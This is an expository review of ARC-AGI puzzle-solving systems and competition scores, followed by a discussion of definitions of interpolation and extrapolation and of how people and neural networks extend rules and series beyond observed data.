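NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, used a similar procedure. Its main network has about four billion weights and a vocabulary of just 16 tokens, including the ten colours. The team first trained it on 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. For each new task, as Nguyen and Trinh describe, the system adds a new set of adjustable weights and trains them in one pass over 128 versions of the examples. It then shows the network 16 views of the test input.

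For each view, NVARC's system writes the output cell by cell and follows every continuation whose total probability stays above 0.2. The probabilities of all possible grids add up to 1, so at most four grids per view can pass this threshold. The system then calculates the probability the network assigns to each of these grids in eight new views. A grid's final score combines these probabilities with the number of times the search found it. The whole procedure takes between 9 and 23 minutes per task on one graphics processor.

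Test-time training and voting can help a lot. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by a developer called N8python, reports that a network with 50 million weights solved 9% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with a single plain answer. With test-time training, 128 candidate answers from different views and two attempts, it solved 47.75%. These figures don't separate the effects of training, voting and the second attempt.

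Test-time training also makes the two methods less distinct. Chollet and colleagues describe the adjusted weights as a program for solving that one task, and the training as a refinement loop that works on weights instead of code. The adjusted network does resemble a rule in that it gives an answer for any input. But nobody can read this program, and its success on the examples is weak evidence that it is right, because it was trained to fit them.

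### Small networks trained only on puzzles

NVARC's network began as a language model trained on text. Another group of systems learns only from grid puzzles. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025. The network stores its current answer and a set of numbers that serves as scratch paper. It updates the scratch paper several times, using the question and the current answer, and then uses the scratch paper to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Every cycle reuses the same few layers, so the network can be small. TRM has seven million weights by the usual count. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

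What makes TRM work is disputed. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a developer called mvakde trained an ordinary small transformer from scratch, without recursion, and got almost the same result on the public tasks. Mvakde also objects to the figure of seven million weights for TRM. TRM learns a separate vector for each puzzle, and mvakde estimates that these vectors add more than a hundred million weights, which makes the system "more like a lookup table". Removing such vectors from mvakde's own network cut its score from 44% to 24%.

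Longer training and more data seem to matter at least as much as the design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that an improved design scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, where it beat TRM by only half a point. It also cites a larger variant, trained for twice as long, that reached 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports a similar rise for TRM, from about 8% to about 15% of the public tasks, after doubling the training and adding puzzles.

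The most extreme system of this kind, CompressARC, trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle. The network has only 76,000 weights, and training minimises the description length of the puzzle instead of searching through programs. CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes on each. Mvakde's transformer also fell to 20%, from 44%, when mvakde trained it on each task separately, so more than half of its original score came from learning on many puzzles at once.

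Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treats grids as pictures, drawing each one on a larger canvas and training a standard image-processing network to turn the input picture into the output picture.

### Which tasks each method solves

In 2024, Wen-Ding Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly by training two language models of the same design on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to output the grid. The two models solved quite different test puzzles. The model that wrote programs did better on tasks that required exact calculation or combined several ideas, while the model that predicted the grid did better with looser visual concepts that are easy to recognise but hard to define in code. Together they solved about 57% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, more than either did alone.

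A system that writes programs can test each one against the examples and discard those that fail. This doesn't help if the right rule is too awkward to write as a program. A system that predicts the answer directly can use concepts it couldn't state, but it has no exact way to check its answer.

Later systems therefore often combine the two. AlexNot is fast enough to leave nearly all of the competition's time for NVARC's system, so Case and Danger ran both and scored 31.53%. They say this shows that combining neural and symbolic methods beats using either alone, but the gain over NVARC's system is too small for a single run to establish. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released model four times on the same hidden tasks and got a mean of 28.96%, 2.6 points lower. They also found that repeated runs of identical systems of this type vary with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

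Nguyen and Trinh combined the methods inside one model. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, give an answer grid and then write a Python program for the same task. If the program reproduced all the examples, its output could serve as the second attempt. They found that programs that passed this test were very likely to be right. The model's score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of the gain came from changes to the procedure around the model rather than from further training. The programs account for only some of that gain, because Nguyen and Trinh also changed other parts of the procedure, including how long the model could think.

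Their attempt to teach a network more rules was less successful. They wrote 12,000 rules as programs, checked that each behaved differently from the others, and used them to generate 95,993 puzzles whose pairs ruled out the most similar competing rules and 12 simple shortcuts. Training on these puzzles did not improve NVARC's model on real tasks, probably because the puzzles varied in the wrong ways. For instance, the output had the same shape as the input in 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks.

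### Competition scores

ARC-AGI-2 has three sets of 120 evaluation tasks, and scores on different sets are not directly comparable:

- The *public* tasks are on the internet with their answers. Developers can study them, and language models may have trained on them.
- The *semi-private* tasks are unpublished, but ARC Prize has used them to test commercial models over the internet, so they could have leaked.
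- The *private* tasks have never left the competition's own computers, and they decide the winners.

Despite its name, the public leaderboard on the website Kaggle during the 2026 competition showed scores on the semi-private tasks, not the public set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot alone | 13.33% | Public |
| AlexNot with NVARC's 2025 system | 31.53% | Semi-private |
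| NVARC's model after more training by Nguyen and Trinh | 33.06% (mean of five runs) | Semi-private |
| Network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch | 35.69% | Semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-27B with the procedure of Nguyen and Trinh | 44.03% | Semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% | Semi-private |
| NVARC, winner in 2025 | 24.03% | Private |
| Yi-Chia Chen, winner in 2026 | 91.25% | Private |

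Case and Danger describe AlexNot's 13.33% as on par with the top three private scores of 2025, the third of which was 12.64%. But AlexNot's score is on the public tasks. AlexNot doesn't learn from public answers as a neural network might, but its designers could look at those tasks while building it. The difference between sets is sometimes small. For example, *Modality-Driven Search* reports 76.11% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones for the same system. Even so, AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks without a neural network and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per task, while leading language models in early 2025 could solve only a few percent.

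The rules also limit computing power, which makes these scores different from those of commercial models. A competition entry has at most 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access, to attempt the semi-private and private tasks. This comes to 12 minutes of one processor's time per task.

Under those limits, Chen's entry, called Fields Model, raised the best private score from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85%, the threshold for a bonus prize, when the foundation announced the results on December 4. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives the 91.25% and describes the award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but neither article explains how Chen's system works. The score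 proves that a small offline system can solve nearly all of these tasks, but it is not yet clear whether this one did so by stating rules or by predicting answers directly.

Better open models probably explain part of the rise. Within the same limits, Nguyen and Trinh gained about four points by improving NVARC's model, while they scored 44.03% and 56.67% with two newer reasoning models. But a large language model isn't necessary for a respectable score. Faisal reports 35.69% for a 76-million-weight network trained from scratch, which did better than NVARC's model with about fifty times as many weights. Earlier, in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) described a 200-million-weight model that scored 27% on the same semi-private tasks.

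### Do people search for programs?

People don't have time to consider the 804,357 candidates in the search above, so if they solve these puzzles by searching for a program, they must search very differently. In 2024, Joshua Rule and colleagues proposed that people search through ways of *revising* a program. They taught people 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another, for example by removing or reordering items. People saw a list, predicted its new form, learned the right answer, and moved on to the next list.

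Rule and colleagues' model searches over metaprograms, which are programs that change other programs. Such a learner might begin by memorising Example 1 of the grid task as "if the 1 is at the top left, put it at the bottom right". One revision replaces the colour 1 with a variable, and another replaces the particular corner with "the opposite corner". These two revisions produce a general rule that would take many steps to build from nothing. The model matched people's learning more closely than the alternatives did, with far less searching. The computation it needed to match the typical person was also compatible with cautious estimates of how much thinking people can do in the time. This makes program search a plausible account of human learning, but a good fit doesn't show that people's rules take the form of programs.

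Wrong answers can also test the idea, because a wrong rule, correctly applied, produces a particular grid, while a random slip could produce almost any. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, took 6,261 different wrong grids that people had drawn for ARC-AGI-1 tasks, after filtering out likely slips. For each one, they gave a language model the correct program and the wrong grid, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that grid. They then ran every edited program and kept those that produced its target grid.

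This reproduced 49.1% of the wrong attempts, with fewer than three edits on average. On the tasks where LeGris and colleagues tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, they reproduced only 25.8% of the attempts. People's mistakes are often a few changes away from the right rule, but one change is frequently not enough to reproduce them.

The wrong programs were also simpler. On tasks where a person had written a correct program, they were 19.1% shorter than the correct one. Editing tends to shorten programs anyway, so LeGris and colleagues repeated the procedure with correct answers as the target, and those programs were only 5.2% shorter. In one task, the solver has to try all eight rotations and reflections of a framed pattern and pick the one that fits the coloured cells around it. Two common wrong answers match a program that skips the comparison and always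 applies the same rotation or reflection.

About 20.9% of the reproduced errors came from programs that fit some of the examples but not all. One such program picks the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. Another 1.7% came from programs that fit every example and still gave the wrong grid, so those people could not have found their mistake by checking the examples.

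People also seem to settle on a rule early. On the tasks with human-written programs, among the rules that fit only some examples, 41.0% fit the first ones on the screen and none of the later ones. If order didn't matter, rules that fit only the last examples should be just as common, but they made up at most 21.5%. But designers may put the simplest example first, which would produce the same pattern even if people gave every example equal attention.

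None of this proves that a person had a particular program in mind. The language model saw the wrong answer before proposing the edits, and two or more programs explained about half of the reproduced errors equally well. About half of all the wrong attempts have no such explanation so far. LeGris and colleagues present the programs as descriptions of the rule a person may have applied, not of how the person found it.

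The researchers applied the same method to 4,166 wrong grids from open reasoning models and again reproduced about half of them. Like people, the models simplified the rule, ignored some of the examples and relied on the wrong features of objects. How much they did this depended on how much reasoning effort they were allowed.

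## What interpolation and extrapolation mean

A solver has to apply its rule to a case it hasn't seen, whether or not it states the rule. The risk depends partly on where the new case lies relative to the observations.

In one dimension, suppose a learner has seen the values 2, 4 and 6 at positions 1, 2 and 3. Estimating the value at 2.5 is *interpolation*, because 2.5 lies among the observed positions. Predicting the value at 4 is *extrapolation*, because 4 lies beyond them. Filling the gap in 1, 3, 5, __, 9 is also interpolation, because the blank lies between known values. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites definitions from the 1940s by Kolmogorov and Wiener, who studied signals over time. They defined extrapolation as predicting a signal's future and interpolation as estimating its value between two measurements.

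The observations don't settle the answer in either interpolation or extrapolation, but they usually constrain interpolation more. For example, the rules 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) all fit 2, 4, 6, whatever the value of c. They give 5 − 0.375c at position 2.5 and 8 + 6c at position 4, so a change in c moves the second answer 16 times as far as the first. At position 10, raising c by 1 moves the answer by 504. This comparison works because the rules are smooth, whereas a rule that can jump could give any value at 2.5.

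### The convex hull

In more than one dimension, we usually count a point as "among" the observed points if it lies in their *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the observed points, with weights that add up to 1 and are never negative.

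Suppose the observations are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), so that the hull is a triangle.

- The point (1, 1) is ½ × (0, 0) + ¼ × (4, 0) + ¼ × (0, 4). It lies in the hull, so answering for it is interpolation.
- The point (3, 3) needs a weight of ¾ on (4, 0) and ¾ on (0, 4). These already add up to 1½, so (0, 0) would need a weight of −½. The point lies outside the hull, and answering for it is extrapolation.

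Both coordinates of (3, 3) are between 0 and 4, which are values the learner has seen. Only their combination is new.

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, adds a third category. If the weights may be negative but must still add up to 1, the weighted sums cover every point on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the observations. Ord uses "extrapolation" only for answering at points in this space but outside the hull, and *hyperpolation* for answering at points outside the space. For example, a learner that has seen only (0, 0) and (4, 0) must hyperpolate to answer at (1, 1), because both observations lie on the horizontal axis and (1, 1) does not.

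We can sometimes infer how a rule extends in a direction in which the examples don't vary. Ord gives the example of a lamp that throws a patch of light on a wall. The edge of the patch follows the curve √(x² + 1), which is the slice at y = 1 through the cone √(x² + y²). The whole cone is a simpler shape than the slice, so someone who prefers simple rules would infer the light filling the room from the patch on the wall. Ord also cites a 2012 experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people generalised in this way.

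Puzzles with few examples often fall into this third category. Three points span at most a plane, but even a two-by-two grid has four dimensions. In the small ARC specimen described earlier, the bottom-right cell is 0 in all three example inputs, so it is 0 in every weighted sum of them. The test input has an 8 there, so it can't be a weighted sum of the examples, yet the specimen is easy to solve. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that when there are more dimensions than observations, a new point almost never lies in the hull, which makes the hull useless as a test.

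### The argument that networks always extrapolate

Balestriero and colleagues wanted to refute the common belief that neural networks work well because they interpolate their training data. Their argument has four steps:

1. Answering for a new case is interpolation if the case lies in the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation if it doesn't.
2. When data have more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never lie in the hull.
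3. Networks nevertheless handle such cases well, sometimes better than people.
4. So interpolation doesn't explain their success, and having to extrapolate doesn't mean that a network will do badly.

Step 2 is surprising because in two dimensions, a few dozen points are enough for the hull to contain most new ones. But in high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a solid is close to its surface. In a flat disc, 81% of the area lies within nine tenths of the radius. In a 100-dimensional ball, the share is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one part in 38,000. Almost all random points therefore lie near the surface, where other points rarely surround them.

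For N training points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues state that a new point will lie in the hull only if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 50 this requires about 670,000 points. For d = 100 it requires

2⁵⁰ / 100 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³

or about 11 trillion. Even small digital images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value.

They take this condition from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi but describe it slightly wrongly. *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988) is about the probability that none of the points lies inside the convex hull of the others. With too few points, a new one will indeed almost certainly fall outside the hull. With more than the stated number, the theorem implies only that at least one of the points probably lies inside the hull of the others, not that any particular new one does. The number needed for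 a new point to fall inside may therefore be even higher, which helps their argument. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) also finds that the number of points must grow at least exponentially with the dimension, and covers several other distributions.

Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues tested them too. They took an image-recognition network, ResNet18, and used the 512 numbers it computes for each image. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images:

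| Numbers kept | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR (small photographs) | ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, checked whole images and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the convex hull of its training set. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about a quarter of the hull's diameter outside it. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation and distinguishes it from leaving the scope of the data, such as using a network trained on shoes to find tumours in liver scans.

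The argument refutes the claim it attacks, because if nearly all test images lie outside the hull, lying inside it can't be the reason a network gets most of them right. But when Marcus said that networks can't extrapolate, he meant to features that never varied in training, such as the last digit in the copying task. He and similar critics aren't referring to the convex hull of pixel values. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the field needs a better geometrical definition of interpolation and extrapolation.

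### Objections to measuring in the raw data

Whether a point lies in the hull of the data depends on how we describe the data. The number 2 lies between 1 and 3, so it is in their hull. If we describe each number x by the pair (x, x²), then 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The line segment between (1, 1) and (3, 9) passes through (2, 5), so (2, 4) is outside their hull, even though the squares add no information.

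*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) gives a case where points that count as interpolation in the original data count as extrapolation after a neural network has transformed them. The paper recommends judging points after the transformation, and measuring the degree of extrapolation instead of using a yes-or-no test.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used this idea to argue against Balestriero and colleagues. The networks in the study had 128 units in their last hidden layer, but the activity of those units might vary in only a few independent ways, just as a number and its square vary together. To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network, an *autoencoder*, to compress the 128 values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then reconstruct them. If the original network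 classified images equally well from the reconstruction, the smaller set of numbers had kept the information needed for classification.

Eight dimensions were enough, and sometimes four. In these low-dimensional spaces, nearly all the test images lay in the convex hull of the training images. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

Bonnasse-Gahot's result doesn't contradict Yousefzadeh's finding that all CIFAR-10 test images fall outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer of a network, because Bonnasse-Gahot measured a smaller space extracted from a layer rather than the layer itself. But the result only partly explains why networks succeed. By its last layer, a network has discarded most of what distinguishes one picture of a cat from another, and tens of thousands of training points easily surround new ones in four dimensions. The hard part is finding a description in which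 new images end up close to the right training images.

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being inside the hull predicted correct answers better than being close to a training image. The 16-dimensional space allowed this comparison because about half the test images were inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image was a much more reliable predictor. An image just outside the hull but near a training image was likely to be classified correctly, while one deep inside the hull but far from any training image was less likely to be. These results come from small networks and two sets of images.

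Barbiero and colleagues had expected such exceptions, though they also say that points outside the hull are generally harder in practice. For example, if the observations form a ring with nothing in the middle, the centre lies in the hull, yet no point inside is farther from the data. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on measuring the effects of pesticides and other exposures, also warns that some regions inside a hull contain little or no data. It describes a way to measure the degree of extrapolation, as the share of the move from an observed point to the new one that lies outside the hull. In the triangle above, moving from (0, 0) to (3, 3) gives one third, because the nearest point of the hull is (2, 2).

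### Definitions that don't use the raw hull

Some researchers define interpolation as filling in between known points along a surface that the network learns. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep-learning models as large curves fitted to data. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher's outline of one of its chapters, adds that real data lie near surfaces with few dimensions, called *manifolds*, and that training finds smooth functions that follow these surfaces well enough to interpolate between known points. Ord gives the example of mobile phones, whose positions in three-dimensional space all lie near the surface of the Earth. The straight line from a phone in London to one in Tokyo runs underground, where there are no phones, so a sensible interpolation between them has to follow the surface. On a closed surface, however, it can be unclear what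 counts as interpolation and what counts as extrapolation, because a loop drawn on a globe, for example, divides it into two finite parts, and neither is obviously the inside.

Others count a case as interpolation if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data. This differs sharply from the hull definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that with high-dimensional data, a learner has to leave the hull even when the new cases come from the same distribution.

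The same paper also applies the hull to whole distributions instead of single cases. Suppose cows stand on grass in 60% of the cow photographs from one source and 80% of those from another. Mixing the two sources can produce any share from 60% to 80%, so testing on a set with 70% is interpolation and testing on one with 10% is extrapolation. A network that has learned to recognise cows by the grass may do well on the 70% set and fail on the 10% set.

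Another definition considers only the quantities in the rule, not the other details of the picture. If a rule makes shapes darker from left to right, one of its quantities is shade. Producing a shade between those in the examples is interpolation, and producing one beyond them is extrapolation. This definition is easy to apply to puzzles built from known rules and hard to apply to anything else.

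All these definitions also depend on which observations count. A language model that continues 2, 4, 6 has three numbers in its input, but it was also trained on a great many other series. The answer 8 lies beyond the three numbers, though the whole puzzle may be well within the range of puzzles in its training data. Ord describes a similar case with systems that turn a photograph into a short video. Predicting the next moment from one still image is hyperpolation, because time doesn't vary within the image. But the system was trained on many pairs of images and videos, so its task may be mostly interpolation among those pairs.

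### Three cases under each definition

The table compares a cat photograph that a trained network hasn't seen, the number after 2, 4, 6 when only those three numbers count as examples, and the pattern ABA applied to the new syllables "wo fe __".

| Definition | New photograph of a cat | Number after 2, 4, 6 | ABA with new syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of the raw data | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Hyperpolation, if each syllable has its own input |
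| Distance to known cases | Usually close | Close, one step past the last position | Depends on how the learner represents syllables |
| Learned surface | Interpolation, if the network has learned how cats vary | Extrapolation | Interpolation only if the learner represents slots |
| Same probability distribution | Interpolation, if it comes from the same source | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| Quantities in the rule | No known rule to apply | Extrapolation, because position 4 is new | Neither, because the rule has no quantities |

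The photograph example explains much of the dispute. When a network processes the cat photograph, it extrapolates by the hull definition and interpolates by two of the others. "Networks always extrapolate" and "networks only interpolate" can therefore both be true, and we can't predict much from either claim until we know which definition it uses.

The definitions largely agree for the series. The definition based on distance is useful because it distinguishes position 4 from position 1,000, which the others treat alike.

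The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" fit the new syllables least well. If every syllable has its own input, "wo" is no closer to "ga" than to "li", and is neither between them nor beyond them. If a learner represents only which syllables match, it doesn't need to extrapolate to new ones. So asking whether a learner can extrapolate is a poor way to find out whether it has variables.

### Matrices with missing values

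In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind built the distinction into an experiment. They wrote a program to generate puzzles like Raven's matrices, which they called *Procedurally Generated Matrices*. Each puzzle has eight panels and eight possible answers for the ninth, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. The rules apply to features of shapes or lines. For example, the shapes in a row might get steadily larger, or a line might appear in the third panel only if it is in exactly one of the first two.

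The colour of a shape could take ten shades of grey, and its size could take ten values. This let the researchers choose which values a network saw in training:

- In the *interpolation* version, training used every second value on each scale, and the test used the values in between.
- In the *extrapolation* version, training used the lower half of each scale, and the test used the upper half.
- In a *neutral* version, training and test used all the values.

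Another version withheld a combination instead of a value. The training puzzles had rules about the colour of lines and the size of shapes, but none about the colour of shapes. Every test puzzle had a rule about the colour of shapes.

Each version had 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. The researchers' best network, the Wild Relation Network, compares panels in pairs and gives each possible answer a score. They measured its accuracy both on new puzzles made like the training ones and on the test puzzles:

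| Version | New puzzles made like the training ones | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| No rules about the colour of shapes in training | 59.1% | 12.5% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores between versions, because the test puzzles may differ in difficulty. Scores should be compared within each row instead. Accuracy fell by about 15 points when the new values lay between the old ones, and by about 52 when they lay beyond them. Even the 17.2% overstates the network's ability, because another network that saw only the eight possible answers, not the puzzle, scored 14.1% on the same version.

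This difference could not have been predicted from the hull of the raw data. One puzzle consists of 16 pictures of 80 by 80 pixels, or 102,400 numbers, so by the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, nearly every test puzzle in both versions lies outside the hull. The definition based on the quantities in the rule separates the two versions and matches the results, but the separation isn't perfect. With ten values and every second one missing from training, one of the five test values is at the end of the scale, outside the training range, and may cause some of the 15-point loss.

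The network may also have failed for a reason that has little to do with rules. Because the puzzles in the two versions have the same abstract structure, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network could not properly perceive shades and sizes outside the range it was trained on. This would not explain the last row, where the shades had appeared in training. There the network had to apply a familiar rule to a feature that had never followed one in training, and it did no better than guessing. This is neither interpolation nor extrapolation by the definition based on quantities, but it was just as hard for the network as extrapolation.

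Barrett and colleagues also trained the network to report which rules and features each puzzle used, but this didn't solve the problem. In the extrapolation version, its accuracy rose to 93.6% on puzzles like the training ones but was 15.5% on the test puzzles. The extra training helped much more with new combinations of familiar rules, raising accuracy from 27.2% to 51.7% on puzzles that combined two features whose rules had not appeared together in training.

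Later networks designed for such puzzles improved much more at interpolation than at extrapolation. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, give these test scores, including one for their own network, PoNG:

| Network | Neutral | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 99.1% | 83.8% | 22.2% |
| PoNG | 98.1% | 75.2% | 19.9% |
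| Slot-Abstractor | 91.5% | 91.6% | 39.3% |

Slot-Abstractor picks out the separate objects in each panel and then compares them. Its accuracy did not drop on values between the training values. On values beyond them, it did better than the other networks but still got most answers wrong. These are specialised networks trained on a single kind of puzzle, so their scores are weak evidence about general reasoning models.

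The size of the gap also depends on the puzzles. Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested PoNG on a set of visual analogies with four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. PoNG scored 98% when the new values lay between the old ones and 68% when they lay beyond them.

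## Continuing a series beyond the observed range

The networks trained on matrix puzzles did much better with values between those seen in training than with values beyond them. People show the same gap on simpler material, and their errors beyond the range are systematic.

### How people extend a curve

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) taught 108 students how one quantity depends on another. On each trial, a student saw a bar showing an amount of an unnamed substance, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student set the length of a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict how much arousal this amount would cause, and then saw the correct length. All 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback: 15 for new amounts within this range, 15 for amounts below it and 15 for amounts above it.

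Each student learned one of three functions:

- a straight line, y = 2.2x + 30;
- a curve that rises and then levels off;
- an inverted U, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12.

By the end of training, the students' predictions were off by an average of 2.4 units, compared with 3.2 units for new amounts within the training range. Outside that range, most students' predictions went in the right direction, far beyond any response they had learned. But past both ends of the range, their predictions were too low for the straight line and too high for both curves.

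A tendency to continue in a straight line would explain the errors on the curves. Both curves bend downwards, so a line drawn onwards from the edge of the training range lies above them. At x = 70 the inverted U has a height of 176.7 and a slope of −3.33. Continued in a straight line to x = 100, it reaches

176.7 − 3.33 × 30 ≈ 77

The true value there is 1.7. The curve is symmetrical, so a straight line from the other edge also reaches 77 at x = 0. The students who extrapolated at both ends predicted, on average, 81 at the high end and 63 at the low end.

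DeLosh and colleagues compared four models of how people might extrapolate. One only stores pairs and generalises to similar ones, and its predictions stayed close to the responses it had learned. Two others fit a formula to all the pairs and extrapolated a long way, but didn't make the same errors as the students. A hybrid called EXAM matched the students best. It doesn't need a general formula. It finds the stored amount closest to the new one, retrieves the response to it, and adjusts that response using the slope between neighbouring memories. For example, if a learner remembers 191.25 for x = 65 and 176.7 for x = 70, the slope is about −2.9, which gives 89 at x = 100.

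EXAM can also explain why students underestimated the straight line. In the model, responses start at zero and move towards the correct values during training. Amounts in the middle of the range also benefit from feedback on neighbours on both sides, so the model learns the edges less fully, which distorts the slope there. This explanation depends on the model's settings, and the match was poorer at the low end. But it fits a later study, *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), in which 521 people were asked to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, which fits because people looking at a plot don't have to remember where the edge points were.

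The averages don't show how much individual students differed. Of the 36 students who learned the inverted U, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end, and two kept giving responses from the training range. Some of the 29 reproduced the true curve almost perfectly. Accuracy within the training range did not predict these differences. The number of different amounts students trained on (8, 20 or 50) also had no reliable effect on extrapolation.

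In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 students to learn each pair, without mentioning any relationship between the two bars. These students extended the inverted U in nearly the same way, so people may extrapolate a pattern even when they aren't asked to look for one.

### Chains of learners

People's preference for straight lines becomes clearer when they learn from one another. In one experiment, 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. The first learner studied 50 pairs of bar lengths and then predicted one length from the other. Each later learner studied the previous learner's predictions as if they were correct, then made new ones. Eight chains started with a rising straight line, eight with a falling one, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

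By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line. Eight had started with it, and 20 of the other 24 had shifted to it. Three chains ended with a falling line, and one had not settled.

The learners' predictions covered the same range as their training, so the experiment did not test extrapolation, but it did offer a way to measure people's prior. If every learner follows Bayes' rule and picks each candidate rule with a probability equal to its posterior, the starting point gradually stops affecting the chain, and learners eventually pick each rule with its prior probability.

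A small example shows how. Suppose that learners consider only a rising and a falling line, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and that a learner's noisy answers suggest the right line 80% of the time. The chain starts with data from a falling line. If the data look falling, the posterior for "falling" is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If the data look rising, the probability of picking "falling" is 0.03. The first learner therefore picks "falling" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.25. This drops to 0.13 for the second learner and 0.10 for the third, which is the prior, so the original data no longer matter.

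A prior should also matter more outside the training range, where the observations constrain the answer less. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral dissertation, supports this. People who had learned a function very well still tended to fall back on prior knowledge when extrapolating.

### Exponential growth

Suppose an index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years from 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.72 times the one before, so continuing the pattern to 1980 gives 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar use this series in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* to show how implausible such a result seems.

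In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that people's intuitive answers follow a simple formula. If a series grows as e^(bx), its true growth factor per step is e^b, but people extrapolate as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Most people took account of only about 20% of the exponent when they saw numbers (β ≈ 0.20) and about 4% when they saw a graph (β ≈ 0.04). α was 1 or a little more.

For the series above, b = 1. With β = 0.20 and α = 1, the growth factor shrinks from 2.72 to 1.22, and the formula gives 402 for 1980. With α = 1.1 it gives 648. A straight line through the last two numbers gives 148 + 5 × 93 = 613, so for this series the formula predicts answers about as low as a straight line would give.

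More observations do not help, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* indicates. But the way the growth is described does matter. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people to estimate the number of infections in an epidemic, giving some of them a daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time:

| Description of the growth | True value | Median estimate | Share of people who underestimated or were otherwise biased |
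|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Doubling times make the problem easier to work out step by step, since a person can keep doubling a number. Even so, the median estimate for the fast epidemic was only about a quarter of the true value.

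People can extrapolate exponential growth more accurately when it is graphed on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale stand for equal ratios, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs. They greatly underestimated its growth on ordinary scales, but their predictions on logarithmic scales were close to correct.

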